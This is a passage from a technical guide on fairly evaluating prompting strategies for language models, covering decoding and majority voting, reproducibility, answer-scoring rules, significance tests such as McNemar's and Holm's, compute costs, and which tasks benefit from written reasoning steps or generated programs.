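$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid q)$$

Greedy decoding follows a single reasoning chain $r$. Suppose the right answer is 25, and four chains with a probability of 0.15 each lead to it, while one chain with a probability of 0.2 leads to 40. The most probable chain gives the wrong answer, but the right answer has a total probability of 0.6, so it will probably win a vote among sampled chains. Voting fails when the wrong answer is more common, as it was in the problem about Kylar's glasses.

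The formula also shows why voting can't improve direct answering much. Without a chain of thought, there are no reasoning paths to sum over. When the answer is a single token, greedy decoding already picks the most probable one, so a vote over forty samples would usually give the same answer.

A change of decoder can therefore change which strategy wins. Wang and colleagues tested PaLM-540B on e-SNLI and RTE, two tasks in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another:

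| Task | Direct, greedy | CoT, greedy | CoT, 40 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 85.8 | 81.0 | 88.4 |
| RTE | 84.8 | 79.1 | 86.3 |

Written steps lowered the model's score by 5 or 6 points with greedy decoding but raised it by 2 or 3 with voting. Someone who ran only the greedy comparison would conclude that chain-of-thought prompting harms performance on this kind of task, even though the model's chains of thought led to the right answer more often than the greedy score suggested. The comparison is uneven in compute, since the last column used 40 long outputs per question and the first used one short output.

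Programs benefit from voting too. Gao and colleagues reported both versions for Codex on GSM8K:

| Decoder | CoT | PAL | PAL minus CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 65.6 | 72.0 | +6.4 |
| Majority of 40 samples | 78.0 | 80.4 | +2.4 |

PAL stays ahead, but voting removes more than half of its lead. One plausible reason is that a model that multiplies wrongly in several samples will probably get several different products, which the vote discards. Voting would then correct some of the same arithmetic errors that an interpreter prevents.

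The 78.0 matches the figure in Wang and colleagues' paper and presumably comes from there. If so, the chain-of-thought column combines two experiments, and voting removes even more of PAL's lead when measured from that paper's own greedy baseline, which is lower. Gao and colleagues also plot the scores for sample counts between 1 and 40, but they estimated the baselines' curves from the two endpoints, so the plot is not evidence of what happens at five or ten samples.

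The table contains an easy way to cheat. Comparing chain-of-thought with voting (78.0) to PAL without it (72.0) would reverse the result.

### What the developers recommend

The older comparisons could at least count on greedy decoding being available and sensible. For many reasoning models it is neither.

In its Qwen3 documentation, Qwen warns users "DO NOT use greedy decoding" in thinking mode, because it can lower performance and cause endless repetition. Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 with thinking on, and a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8 with it off. Top-p limits the choice to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a given share. An evaluator who follows this advice will compare the two modes under different decoding settings.

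The advice changes between versions and isn't always clear. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user PhilippeEiffel pointed out in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation* that two parts of a Qwen3.6 model's page gave different settings. One part recommended a temperature of 1.0 for reasoning tasks with thinking off.

Google strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0 in its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. The advice comes without published measurements, so it doesn't show how many points a greedy run would lose.

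Some newer models don't let the user set the temperature. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach reported in July 2026 that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the setting, and that Google plans to have later generations reject requests that contain it. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet no longer supports the setting either. Requests that include it still succeed, but it has no effect.

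An error message would be better for research than silently ignoring the setting, because an old evaluation script that requests temperature 0 will otherwise run normally, and its author may report greedy decoding when the outputs were randomly sampled. A quick check is to send the same long question ten times. Under greedy decoding, the responses should match for a while before any diverge, as the Feynman texts did for 102 tokens. If they differ within the first few words, the model is probably sampling.

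### Choosing a protocol

For an open model that doesn't reason at length, a single greedy run per strategy is still reasonable. Yuan and colleagues advise running it in FP32. This doubles the memory and time needed, but their method LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and is nearly as consistent. The alternative is to keep the lower precision and fix the order of the additions. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 responses to its prompt about Richard Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, its improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a program for running open models.

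If neither option is available, the evaluator should at least run all three strategies on the same hardware with the same batch size. This prevents a change of machine from looking like an effect of the prompt, although the noise will still be unequal because the outputs differ in length.

A repeatable run gives the same output every time, but its score still depends partly on luck. A slightly different prompt might have tipped a near-tie the other way, and repeating the run doesn't reveal this. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) go further in *Stochastic CHAOS* and argue against deterministic inference altogether. A language model defines a probability distribution over outputs, and in their view one output per question hides both what the model can do and how often it fails.

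They are right about single greedy runs, but their argument isn't a reason to leave rounding noise in. An evaluator can keep the order of additions fixed and still sample at a temperature of 0.7, recording the random seed so that others can reproduce the samples.

For a reasoning model, or any model whose temperature the user can't set, it is better to sample several outputs per question under each strategy and average their accuracy. Yuan and colleagues recommend also reporting the average length and error bars. Averaging reduces the hardware noise too. On AIME24 in BF16, the Qwen-based reasoning model's accuracy in single greedy runs had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across twelve set-ups. Across six set-ups, the standard deviation was 1.7 points when accuracy was averaged over 16 sampled runs and 0.4 when it was averaged over 64. With 64 runs, FP32 was no longer an improvement, as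 its standard deviation was 0.7.

When the evaluator reports average accuracy, the number of runs can differ between strategies, since extra runs make an average more precise but don't tend to raise it. It makes sense to use most of the extra runs on the strategy with the noisiest score, usually the one with the longest outputs. With voting, extra samples do tend to raise the score, so each strategy needs the same number of votes, or the same token budget if the evaluator is comparing strategies at equal cost. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples, which give most of the benefit.

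Some developers recommend different decoding settings for different modes. Using one temperature throughout keeps the comparison simple but may put one mode at a disadvantage. Using each mode's recommended settings is closer to how people use the model, but part of the difference in results may then come from the decoder. Running both versions on a few hundred questions takes little compute compared with the full test, and if the strategies rank differently, the report should include both sets of results.

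## Scoring the answers and testing whether a difference is real

Software has to mark each output right or wrong, but direct answers, chains of thought and programs present their final answers differently. The marking rules can therefore raise or lower one strategy's score. NAAIMES is a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on methods for testing AI. Its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that evaluators may need different prompts for different purposes, but recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders.

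### Finding the answer

Programs are the easiest to mark, because the interpreter returns the value of one named variable. Chain-of-thought outputs are prose, so the scoring software has to pick the answer out from other numbers. A common rule is to take the last number in the output. On the bakery problem, this works if the output ends "so they have 74 loaves left" but not if it ends "they have 74 left of the original 200". Direct answers have the same problem when the model adds an explanation after the number.

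When every exemplar ends with "The answer is", the scoring software can look for the model's answer after that phrase. Zero-shot prompts have no exemplars to set this pattern. Chen and colleagues point out that zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting needs an extra step to extract the answer, while their zero-shot programs return it directly.

Extraction errors can be as large as the effects under study. Suppose a model solves 69% of the questions with a chain of thought, and the software misreads 5% of its correct answers. The measured score is then 65.6%, and the 3.4-point loss is more than half of PAL's lead on GSM8K. To find these errors, someone has to read a sample of outputs from each strategy and check the software's marks. Counting the outputs that contain no number won't reveal them, because the last-number rule nearly always finds a number.

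The software then compares the extracted number with the answer key. It should treat "74", "74.0" and "$74" as the same answer. It also has to allow for small errors in how computers store decimals. Python gives 0.1 + 0.2 as 0.30000000000000004, so an exact comparison would mark a correct program wrong. Chen and colleagues rounded the model's number before comparing it on GSM8K and SVAMP.

If the answer key has 75 cents and a program returns 0.75 dollars, rounding will not make them match, so the evaluator must either accept both or name the unit in all three prompts.

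### Rules that favour one strategy

On FinQA, Chen and colleagues accepted chain-of-thought answers within 0.1% of the reference answer. The model's answer of $3,730,654.07 in the discounted bag example was about 0.13% too high, so it fails at a tolerance of 0.1% but passes at 0.2%. Some real mistakes also fall within the tolerance, such as 2,001 people instead of 2,000. The simplest solution is to score every strategy under both a strict and a loose rule and report both results.

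The AQuA scoring rule probably helped programs. A second prompt picks the option closest to the program's result, so even a wrong number leads to one of the five options, which will sometimes be correct. A chain of thought that reaches a wrong number may end without choosing any option. The evaluator could make the comparison fair by putting the number from the chain of thought through the same second prompt.

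With direct answering, unlike the other strategies, an evaluator can score a single-token answer by the model's probability for the correct token, which removes the luck of sampling. Miller (2024) recommends this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, but it would distort the comparison if chains of thought were scored by greedy decoding. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability for the right answer is spread evenly between one third and 1. Its average probability score is 67%, but greedy decoding gives 75% because it picks the right answer whenever its probability is above one half. The mixed scoring would therefore put direct answering 8 points too low in this case.

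### Programs that crash or return nothing

Evaluations usually count a program as wrong if it contains a syntax error, runs forever or finishes without setting the answer variable. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) applied the same rule to refusals, cut-off outputs and invalid answers. A chain of thought that reaches the token limit before giving an answer should count as wrong too.

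Some crashes come from the evaluator's set-up. Chen and colleagues stopped programs from importing extra modules, because a model could otherwise write code that deletes files. This is sensible, but a correct program that needs another module will fail. If evaluators record why each program failed, they can separate these cases from bad code.

The number of crashes is a poor measure of how many programs are wrong. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), models translated problems into formal languages that a solver can run. Of the 1,495 wrong outputs, 1,230 ran without an error. The proportion ranged from 39% on constraint problems to 100% on planning problems.

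Every strategy's answers need the same check for marking errors. Chen and colleagues inspected 198 PoT answers on TAT-QA that had been marked wrong and found that about ten were correct. Counting those answers as correct without also inspecting the chain-of-thought failures would give PoT an unfair advantage.

### Counting only the disagreements

After marking, the evaluator has a table with one row per question and each strategy's answer marked right or wrong. When comparing two strategies, only the questions that one solves and the other misses help to tell which is better.

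Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the first strategy got right, and $c$ the number that only the second got right. If the strategies are equally good, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test asks how often $n = b + c$ tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed result. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper about a Yiddish language model, uses the exact form of the test, which for $b > c$ is

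$$p = 2\sum_{k=b}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

The factor of 2 is there because either strategy could have come out ahead. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if $p$ is below 0.05. With many disagreements, they can use an approximation, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives as

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

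A value above 3.84 corresponds to $p$ below 0.05. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free software library for these calculations, uses the exact form when there are fewer than 25 disagreements and the approximation otherwise.

Comparing the two totals as if they came from different sets of questions wastes information, because it ignores the pairing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions. For a model that solves half of them, a gap must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, but only about 8 points in a typical paired comparison.

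### Repeat Copy: a gap of four questions

On Repeat Copy, Codex got 26 of 32 questions right with direct answers and 22 with a chain of thought, which Gao and colleagues called surprising. They give only the totals, but these still limit the possible results of the test.

The strongest case for direct answering is that it solved everything the chain of thought solved, plus four more. Then $b = 4$, $c = 0$ and

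$$p = 2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.125$$

Any other split with the same totals gives a larger $p$. If direct answering won five questions and lost one, $p$ is 0.22. The result may be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that written steps hurt on this task.

The usual 95% interval is also unreliable on such a small task. It is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/N}$ for a score $s$ on $N$ questions. PAL got 29 of the 32 questions right, which gives an interval from 80.5% to an impossible 100.7%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show with simulated data that such intervals are too narrow on small benchmarks. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for PAL's score runs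 from about 76% to 97%.

Miller recommends the usual formula for evaluations with many questions. On a benchmark the size of GSM8K, the choice of formula makes almost no difference.

### GSM8K: a gap of 84 questions

PAL's lead over chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K is 6.4% of 1,319 questions, or about 84. Suppose that PAL alone solved 184 questions and the chain of thought alone solved 100. These two numbers are assumed, and only their difference comes from the paper. Then

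$$\chi^2 = \frac{(184-100-1)^2}{184+100} = \frac{6889}{284} \approx 24.3$$

and $p$ is below one in a million.

The assumption of 284 disagreements is plausible. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models is usually close to $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the accuracy of one of them. For GSM8K, this implies about 300 disagreements. However, two prompts for the same model may produce fewer disagreements than two different models.

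The conclusion doesn't depend on the assumption. The two strategies would disagree most often if they never failed on the same question. In that case, PAL alone would have solved 454 questions and the chain of thought alone 370, and $p$ would still be about 0.004.

The same calculation works for any published pair of totals. The first value of $p$ in the table applies if the higher-scoring strategy was correct on every question that only one strategy got right. The second applies if the two strategies never both failed on the same question. The true value lies between them.

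| Comparison on Codex | Questions | Gap in questions | Lowest $p$ | Highest $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat Copy, direct over CoT | 32 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.45 |
| Repeat Copy, PAL over CoT | 32 | 7 | 0.016 | 0.09 |
| Penguins, CoT over direct | 149 | 12 | 0.0005 | 0.20 |
| SingleOp, direct over CoT | 562 | 7 | 0.016 | 0.52 |
| SVAMP, PAL over CoT | 1,000 | 46 | below 0.001 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K, PAL over CoT | 1,319 | 84 | below 0.001 | 0.004 |

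For the middle rows, the totals can't settle the matter. Publishing the right or wrong mark for each question would, and it costs nothing. (Some of these scores are averages over three runs, and some of the direct scores come from another team, so the counts are approximate.)

### How many questions are enough

An evaluator can also work out in advance how small a gap a benchmark can detect. In Miller's formula, the number of questions needed is

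$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, v}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the gap and $v$ is the variance of the difference on a single question. The two constants set a 5% risk of finding a gap that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting one that is. With $v = 1/9$ and a gap of 3 points, Miller gets 969 questions and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

That value of $v$ assumes that repeated sampling adds no noise. With one right-or-wrong answer per question, $v$ is roughly the share of questions on which the strategies disagree. If they disagree on 284 of 1,319 questions, $v$ is 0.215, and detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,900 questions, more than GSM8K's test set has.

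Related questions measure a score less precisely than the same number of independent questions. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which has many versions of each question, made from a template. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points with ten versions each of ten templates. McNemar's test treats every question as independent, so it would give too small a $p$ if the differences between strategies also cluster within groups of related questions. This is a concern for Kutakh's test of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the sample repeated some problems up to eight times. Miller's solution is to calculate the standard error from whole groups of related questions, although Qiu found that resampling whole groups still gave intervals that were too narrow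 when there were only ten groups.

### Testing many differences at once

Comparing three strategies in pairs on thirteen tasks takes 39 tests. If no strategy were better than another, about two of the 39 would give a p-value below 0.05 by chance. A false positive is more likely when someone chooses a row to test because it stands out in the table, as Repeat Copy does.

Holm's procedure corrects for this. It sorts the $p$-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first $p$-value that exceeds its threshold. With 39 tests, the first threshold is about 0.0013. The $p$-value for the GSM8K result under the assumed split is well below this, but the lowest possible $p$-value for PAL's lead over chain of thought on Repeat Copy is 0.016.

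Chandrahas applied the correction to published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. All eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were significant when tested individually, but three were no longer significant after correcting for all 36 pairs.

Correcting for every possible comparison makes real differences harder to detect, so it helps to decide beforehand which comparisons matter. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) specified 28 comparisons in writing before the main test, labelled the other 12 exploratory, and reported the correction both for the 28 and for all 40.

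PAL scored above chain-of-thought prompting on all thirteen tasks, and that consistency is also evidence of a difference. If each task were an independent coin toss, all thirteen would favor the same method once in 4,096 trials. The tasks aren't fully independent, since GSM-HARD reuses the GSM8K questions, but the overall pattern is still stronger evidence for PAL than several of the individual results.

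### New prompts and new questions

PAL's GSM8K score had a standard deviation of only 0.16 points across the three exemplar orders Gao and colleagues tested. All three runs used the same 1,319 questions, so this figure measures only how much the score might change with another order of exemplars. The standard error from the choice of questions is about 1.2 points, nearly eight times as large, so 0.16 points understates the score's margin of error.

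Wang distinguishes prediction noise, the variation between outputs on the same question, from data noise, the variation due to the choice of questions. Rerunning a benchmark can reveal only prediction noise. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, another gets 52, and both give the same answers every time. Reruns would show no variation, but a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

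Which noise matters depends on which kind of accuracy is being compared. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the specific questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Someone comparing prompting strategies nearly always wants generalized accuracy, because the aim is to learn which strategy works better on new questions, not just on those in a benchmark such as GSM8K.

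For PAL's lead on GSM8K, the evaluator can add the variance from the questions to the variance from the exemplar orders. The questions alone give a standard error of about 1.3 points under the assumed split. Including the exemplar orders, averaged over three runs, raises it to about 1.4. The 6.4-point lead is still more than four times that. Hardware noise would increase the standard error slightly.

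Two runs with similar totals can also differ on many individual questions because of prediction noise. In the study of mechanical limits, Claude Opus 5 correctly rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems of one type in a first run and 8 in a second, but it gave the same verdict both times on only 11. If two prompts disagree on 7 of 18 questions, that may therefore be no more than the variation between two runs of the same prompt.

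### Cost and equal computation

Written steps and programs take more computation than direct answers, so a table of accuracies should also report answer length, total computation or price. The difference between methods depends on which of these the evaluator measures. Suppose a direct prompt has 300 tokens and its answer has 4, while a chain-of-thought prompt has 1,000 and its answer has 284. The chain-of-thought answer is 71 times as long, but the total computation is only about 4 times as large, because a model does roughly as much arithmetic for each token it reads as for each one it writes. If the provider charges five times as much per output token as per input token, the price is about 7.6 times as high.

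Waiting time is closer to the first figure, because the model reads the prompt all at once but writes one token after another. Running a program adds more time, usually a fraction of a second. The evaluator should therefore report input tokens, output tokens (including any hidden reasoning) and time per question separately.

There is a good case for also comparing strategies at equal computation. If one strategy gets more computation than another, its higher score may come from the extra computation, and someone with a fixed budget could perhaps have used that computation better in another way. Chen and colleagues' results with Codex make a rough version of this comparison possible, because they include both single outputs and votes over 40:

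| Task | One CoT | 40 CoT votes | One program | 40 program votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.1 | 78.0 | 71.6 | 80.0 |
| SVAMP | 76.4 | 86.8 | 85.2 | 89.1 |
| AQuA | 45.3 | 52.0 | 54.1 | 58.6 |
| FinQA | 40.4 | 44.4 | 64.5 | 68.1 |
| ConvFinQA | 45.6 | 47.9 | 64.6 | 67.3 |

On GSM8K, a majority vote over 40 chains of thought scores 6.4 points higher than a single program but takes many times as much computation. When both methods use 40 votes, programs lead by 2 points, or about 26 questions. That gap would be significant only if the two methods disagreed on no more than about 160 questions. On FinQA, voting hardly helps chain-of-thought, which with 40 votes still scores 20 points below a single program. A model that regularly gets the division wrong won't produce a reliable majority for the right answer.

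Strategies given the same number of samples can still use slightly different amounts of computation, because programs and chains of thought differ in length. It is better to plot each strategy's accuracy against the average number of tokens it uses, for example with 1, 5, 10 and 40 samples, and compare the curves at the same token budget.

Direct answering is hard to include in such a plot because voting barely improves it. Its curve is almost flat, so at a large budget it will nearly always score below the other methods. A fairer comparison may use the same budget to get direct answers from a larger model. In the illustration above, a model about four times the size could answer directly with the same amount of computation as the smaller model's chain of thought.

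## Which tasks gain from written steps and which from programs

Written steps cost several times as much as a direct answer, so they only make sense on tasks where they raise accuracy. To identify those tasks, Sprague and colleagues collected published comparisons of direct answering and chain-of-thought prompting, then ran their own.

### What 110 papers reported

"To CoT or not to CoT?" started with 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and kept the 516 that mentioned chain of thought at least twice. Of these, 110 compared it with direct answering using the same model and dataset, which gave 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. If a paper had tried several prompts for a strategy, only the best one counted. The tasks were sorted into 14 categories by their descriptions, without considering the scores.

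Chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network), 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. In the other categories, average accuracy was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it. Sprague and colleagues did not count this 0.7-point difference as a success for chain of thought, because several direct prompts using the same extra computation might have helped as much.

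Some papers reported large gains outside the three leading categories, but many of their tasks contained some calculation or logic. BIG-Bench Hard, which Sprague and colleagues had classified under mixed datasets, includes a task about following directions that can be solved by counting steps. The Moral Scenarios questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, require two separate judgements, which the model has to combine to choose an option.

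Other exceptions are harder to explain this way. They include ScienceQA (school science questions), CommitmentBank (which tests whether a speaker is committed to the truth of a statement), a private dataset for rating dialogues, and getting a model to state how confident it is.

This reasoning risks being circular, since anyone who looks for a symbolic element after seeing a large gain will often find one. The averages don't have this problem, because the categories did not depend on the scores.

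### Twenty datasets and fourteen models

In their own experiments, Sprague and colleagues ran 14 models on 20 datasets with greedy decoding. The table gives average accuracy in percent for prompts without examples.

| Category | Example | Direct | CoT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | GSM8K | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | BIG-Bench Hard | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | MMLU | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 |
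| Soft reasoning | MuSR | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 |

"To CoT or not to CoT?" defines a problem as symbolic if it has a natural, widely accepted formal system, as 12 × 4 has in arithmetic. A CommonsenseQA question that isn't symbolic asks where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. A model that knows about waterfalls can answer directly, and writing steps won't supply that knowledge if the model lacks it. Soft reasoning falls between these two kinds and covers questions in ordinary language that take more than a simple inference.

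The largest gain on any dataset was on GSM8K, where Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, rose from 20.7% to 87.9%.

The average gain on mathematics probably understates the effect. It includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which every model scored between 18% and 28% under both strategies, where guessing would give 25%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 25.4% with a chain of thought, although the Wharton study found a clear gain for the same model on the hardest GPQA questions. The options or the answer key may have been out of order in Sprague and colleagues' run. Without GPQA, the average gain would be about 37 points.

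Across the 13 datasets in the last three categories, 59 of the 182 model and dataset pairs showed a significant gain after correction for multiple comparisons. Of these, 26 were on MMLU and its harder version, MMLU Pro, and ten were on StrategyQA. StrategyQA questions require several facts. For example, a model can answer whether Aristotle used a laptop by recalling when he lived and when laptops appeared.

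Adding exemplars hardly changed which datasets benefited from written steps. Four common wordings of the step-by-step instruction also gave similar results, at least for Llama 3.1 8B on the seven datasets tested.

### The equals sign

MMLU covers many subjects, so an average gain on it doesn't show which questions benefited. Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in the questions and outputs to predict where a chain of thought would help. They found that checking only for an equals sign in the question or the model's output worked just as well.

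For GPT-4o, about 10% of MMLU questions had an equals sign, and these questions accounted for 2.4 of the 4.2 points gained from chain of thought. Chain of thought raised accuracy by about 23 points on them and by only 2 points on the rest.

The paper's best-known figure is that up to 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign, but the share varied widely between models. It was 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, whose total gain was only 1.9 points, 58% for GPT-4o and 10% for Llama 2 7B. The median across the 14 models was 62%. The evidence is stronger on MMLU Pro, where roughly 40% of the questions fell into this group. The median share there was 89%, and GPT-4o's was 97%.

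The equals sign helps explain a gain afterwards but is less useful for choosing a prompting strategy beforehand, because it often appears only in the chain of thought. Someone who wants to avoid generating unnecessary steps would have to predict from the question alone whether the model will write an equation.

### Tasks on which written steps do harm

Sprague and colleagues found many small losses from chain of thought but no pattern in them. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked to psychology for a pattern. They chose six tasks on which people do worse when they put their thinking into words, expanded each into a test for language models, and ran the tests with and without chain of thought.

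In the first task, the model sees 15 artificial words from a set and has to judge whether a new one belongs to it. A diagram of six points joined by lettered arrows defines the set. Half of the 4,400 test words belong, and the other half have one letter changed. People often learn to recognise such words without being able to state the rule.

GPT-4o scored 87.5% on this task with direct answers and 64.4% with a chain of thought. This loss of 23.1 points is the largest for a single model in the paper's main results for the task. The abstract gives a larger figure, 36.3 points, but that compares two models. On a subset of 440 problems, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, and GPT-4o scored 94.0% with direct answers. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the baseline because they could not turn off o1-preview's reasoning. In their discussion, they also compare the 94.0% with GPT-4o's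 own chain-of-thought score of 62.5%. If both scores come from the same problems, GPT-4o lost about 31.5 points.

The 440 problems may also have been unusually favourable to direct answering, since GPT-4o scored 6.5 points higher on them than on the full set. Not every model did worse with a chain of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 65.9% to 67.7%, though the gain was too small to be significant.

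In the second task, the model is given a face and has to find the same person among five pictures. All the people share such traits as age, hair and eye colour, so describing the face in words doesn't help. All six models tested did worse with a chain of thought, though one model's drop could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's score fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.

The third task shows most clearly how written steps can mislead a model. The model has to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belongs to, and it receives the correct answer after each guess. One feature predicts the group for eight of the ten vehicles. Each vehicle also has a unique license plate, so a model that matches plates to earlier answers can get all ten right on its second pass through the list.

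GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average with direct answers and 12.5 with a chain of thought, where it often had not finished when the test stopped at 15. Its chain-of-thought score levelled off at eight out of ten, which is the score for following the tempting rule and ignoring the exceptions. When Liu and colleagues told the model to match license plates, it did as well with a chain of thought as with direct answers. The model could therefore use the right strategy while reasoning in steps, but did not choose it unprompted.

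On the other three tasks, the effects seen in people did not carry over to models. Asking people to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true makes them worse at noticing the contradiction, but on one set of such pairs chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2% to 93.9%. It made no significant difference on a question about tilting glasses of water. It mostly helped models choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features, perhaps because they can look back at the whole list, which a person has to remember.

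Human performance is therefore only a rough guide, but it was better than picking tasks at random. Liu and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples of 50 results from Sprague and colleagues' results, and none had as large an average loss as the 50 results from Liu and colleagues.

Chain of thought is also weak at planning, which Sprague and colleagues mostly left out. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, a 2024 study of block-stacking puzzles, found only limited improvements from chain of thought, even though they were very simple puzzles.

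### When a program fits the task

An interpreter can help only if the model can express the solution as code. In the river question, a program could do little more than store the word "waterfall" in a variable and print it, which is equivalent to answering directly.

Tasks with a clear formal structure suit programs better, but that structure doesn't guarantee that programs will outperform written steps. In *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) chose 14 tasks that code can solve in principle. They told each model to answer either with text only or with code. The text prompt allowed written steps, so it is closer to chain-of-thought prompting than to direct answering. The table gives success rates in percent for nine of the tasks. They ran o1-preview only on tasks that were still difficult for it.

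| Task | GPT-4o, text | GPT-4o, code | o1-preview, text | o1-preview, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying large numbers | 38 | 100 | – | – |
| Letters (symbolic) | 71 | 100 | – | – |
| Path planning | 44 | 71 | 61 | 59 |
| GSM-HARD | 80 | 82 | – | – |
| Game of 24 | 23 | 5 | 69 | 82 |
| BoxLift (planning) | 57 | 30 | 56 | 86 |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 52 | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| Logical deduction | 91 | 79 | – | – |
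| Date understanding | 88 | 64 | – | – |

GPT-4o did better with code on five of the 14 tasks and with text on the other nine. Code was perfect for multiplication, where the program is a single line. On BoxLift and Blocksworld, the program has to check constraints, search for a good plan and simulate the result, and an error in any part can ruin the answer. One BoxLift program ran in an endless loop, while the text answer to the same problem was partly right.

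The Game of 24 asks for an expression that combines given numbers to make 24. With 1, 4, 6 and 12, one solution is 12 × (6 − 4) × 1. A good program tries the possible orders and operations until one works. But models often guessed a single expression and used Python only to check it. If the guess was wrong, the program returned its value without bringing the model closer to a solution.

GPT-4o's score on this task depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It scored 5% when told simply to use code and 88% when the question came with the standard instructions from AutoGen, a software framework for building agents. Those instructions also led it to answer mostly with code.

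Results on date questions conflict. With Codex, PAL beat chain-of-thought prompting on Date by 76.2% to 64.8%, but GPT-4o did 24 points worse with code than with text. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues argue that code restricts how a model can reason. That may be part of the reason, but PAL's prompt also included solved examples that showed how to handle dates in Python, while the GPT-4o prompt included none. Models had also become much better at reasoning in text by then.

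Whether text or code works better on a task also seems to depend on the model. Code worked better for o1-preview on four of its five tasks, including three on which text had worked better for GPT-4o. On BoxLift, code lowered GPT-4o's score by 27 points and raised o1-preview's by 30.

### Letting the model choose

If neither strategy is always better, a model should ideally choose between them for each question. GPT-4o did this poorly when Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues gave it OpenAI's code tool and let it decide when to use it. It multiplied small numbers correctly in text and used code for very large ones, but for medium-sized numbers it often relied on text and got the answer wrong. Two weaker models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5, used code as soon as the multiplication became slightly difficult, and got every answer right.

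Choosing between text and code by asking models to rate their chances of success with each worked worse than always using either one. Across six models, this approach scored an average of 69.4, on a scale where 100 means matching the best method on every task, compared with 73.9 for always using text and 77.2 for always using code. The highest average, 79.5, came from producing both answers and then having the model combine them. That takes three outputs per question, so some of the advantage may come from the extra computation.

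### Stories with a formula inside

Some tasks that look like pure common sense have a formal structure. Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023) built 756 such problems for *MuSR* by generating hidden facts and then having GPT-4 write stories around them. In the murder mysteries, which are about 1,000 words long, the murderer is the suspect with a means, a motive and an opportunity. The story never states these directly, so the model has to infer them from details.

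The team allocation problems are a natural test for programs. Each has three people and two tasks, so two people must share one of the tasks. Behind the story, every person has a skill score of 0, 1 or 2 for each task, and every pair has a teamwork score. The correct assignment $a$ is the one with the highest value of

$$\text{skill}(a) + \text{teamwork}(a)$$

One person works alone on one of the two tasks, so there are only six assignments to compare. A short program can compare them without error once it has the scores. But the model has to estimate nine scores from the story, six for skills and three for pairs. If the story mentions that a cook walked out during last year's busiest dinner, the model has to decide whether this means a 0 or a 1 for kitchen work, and the interpreter can't check that decision.

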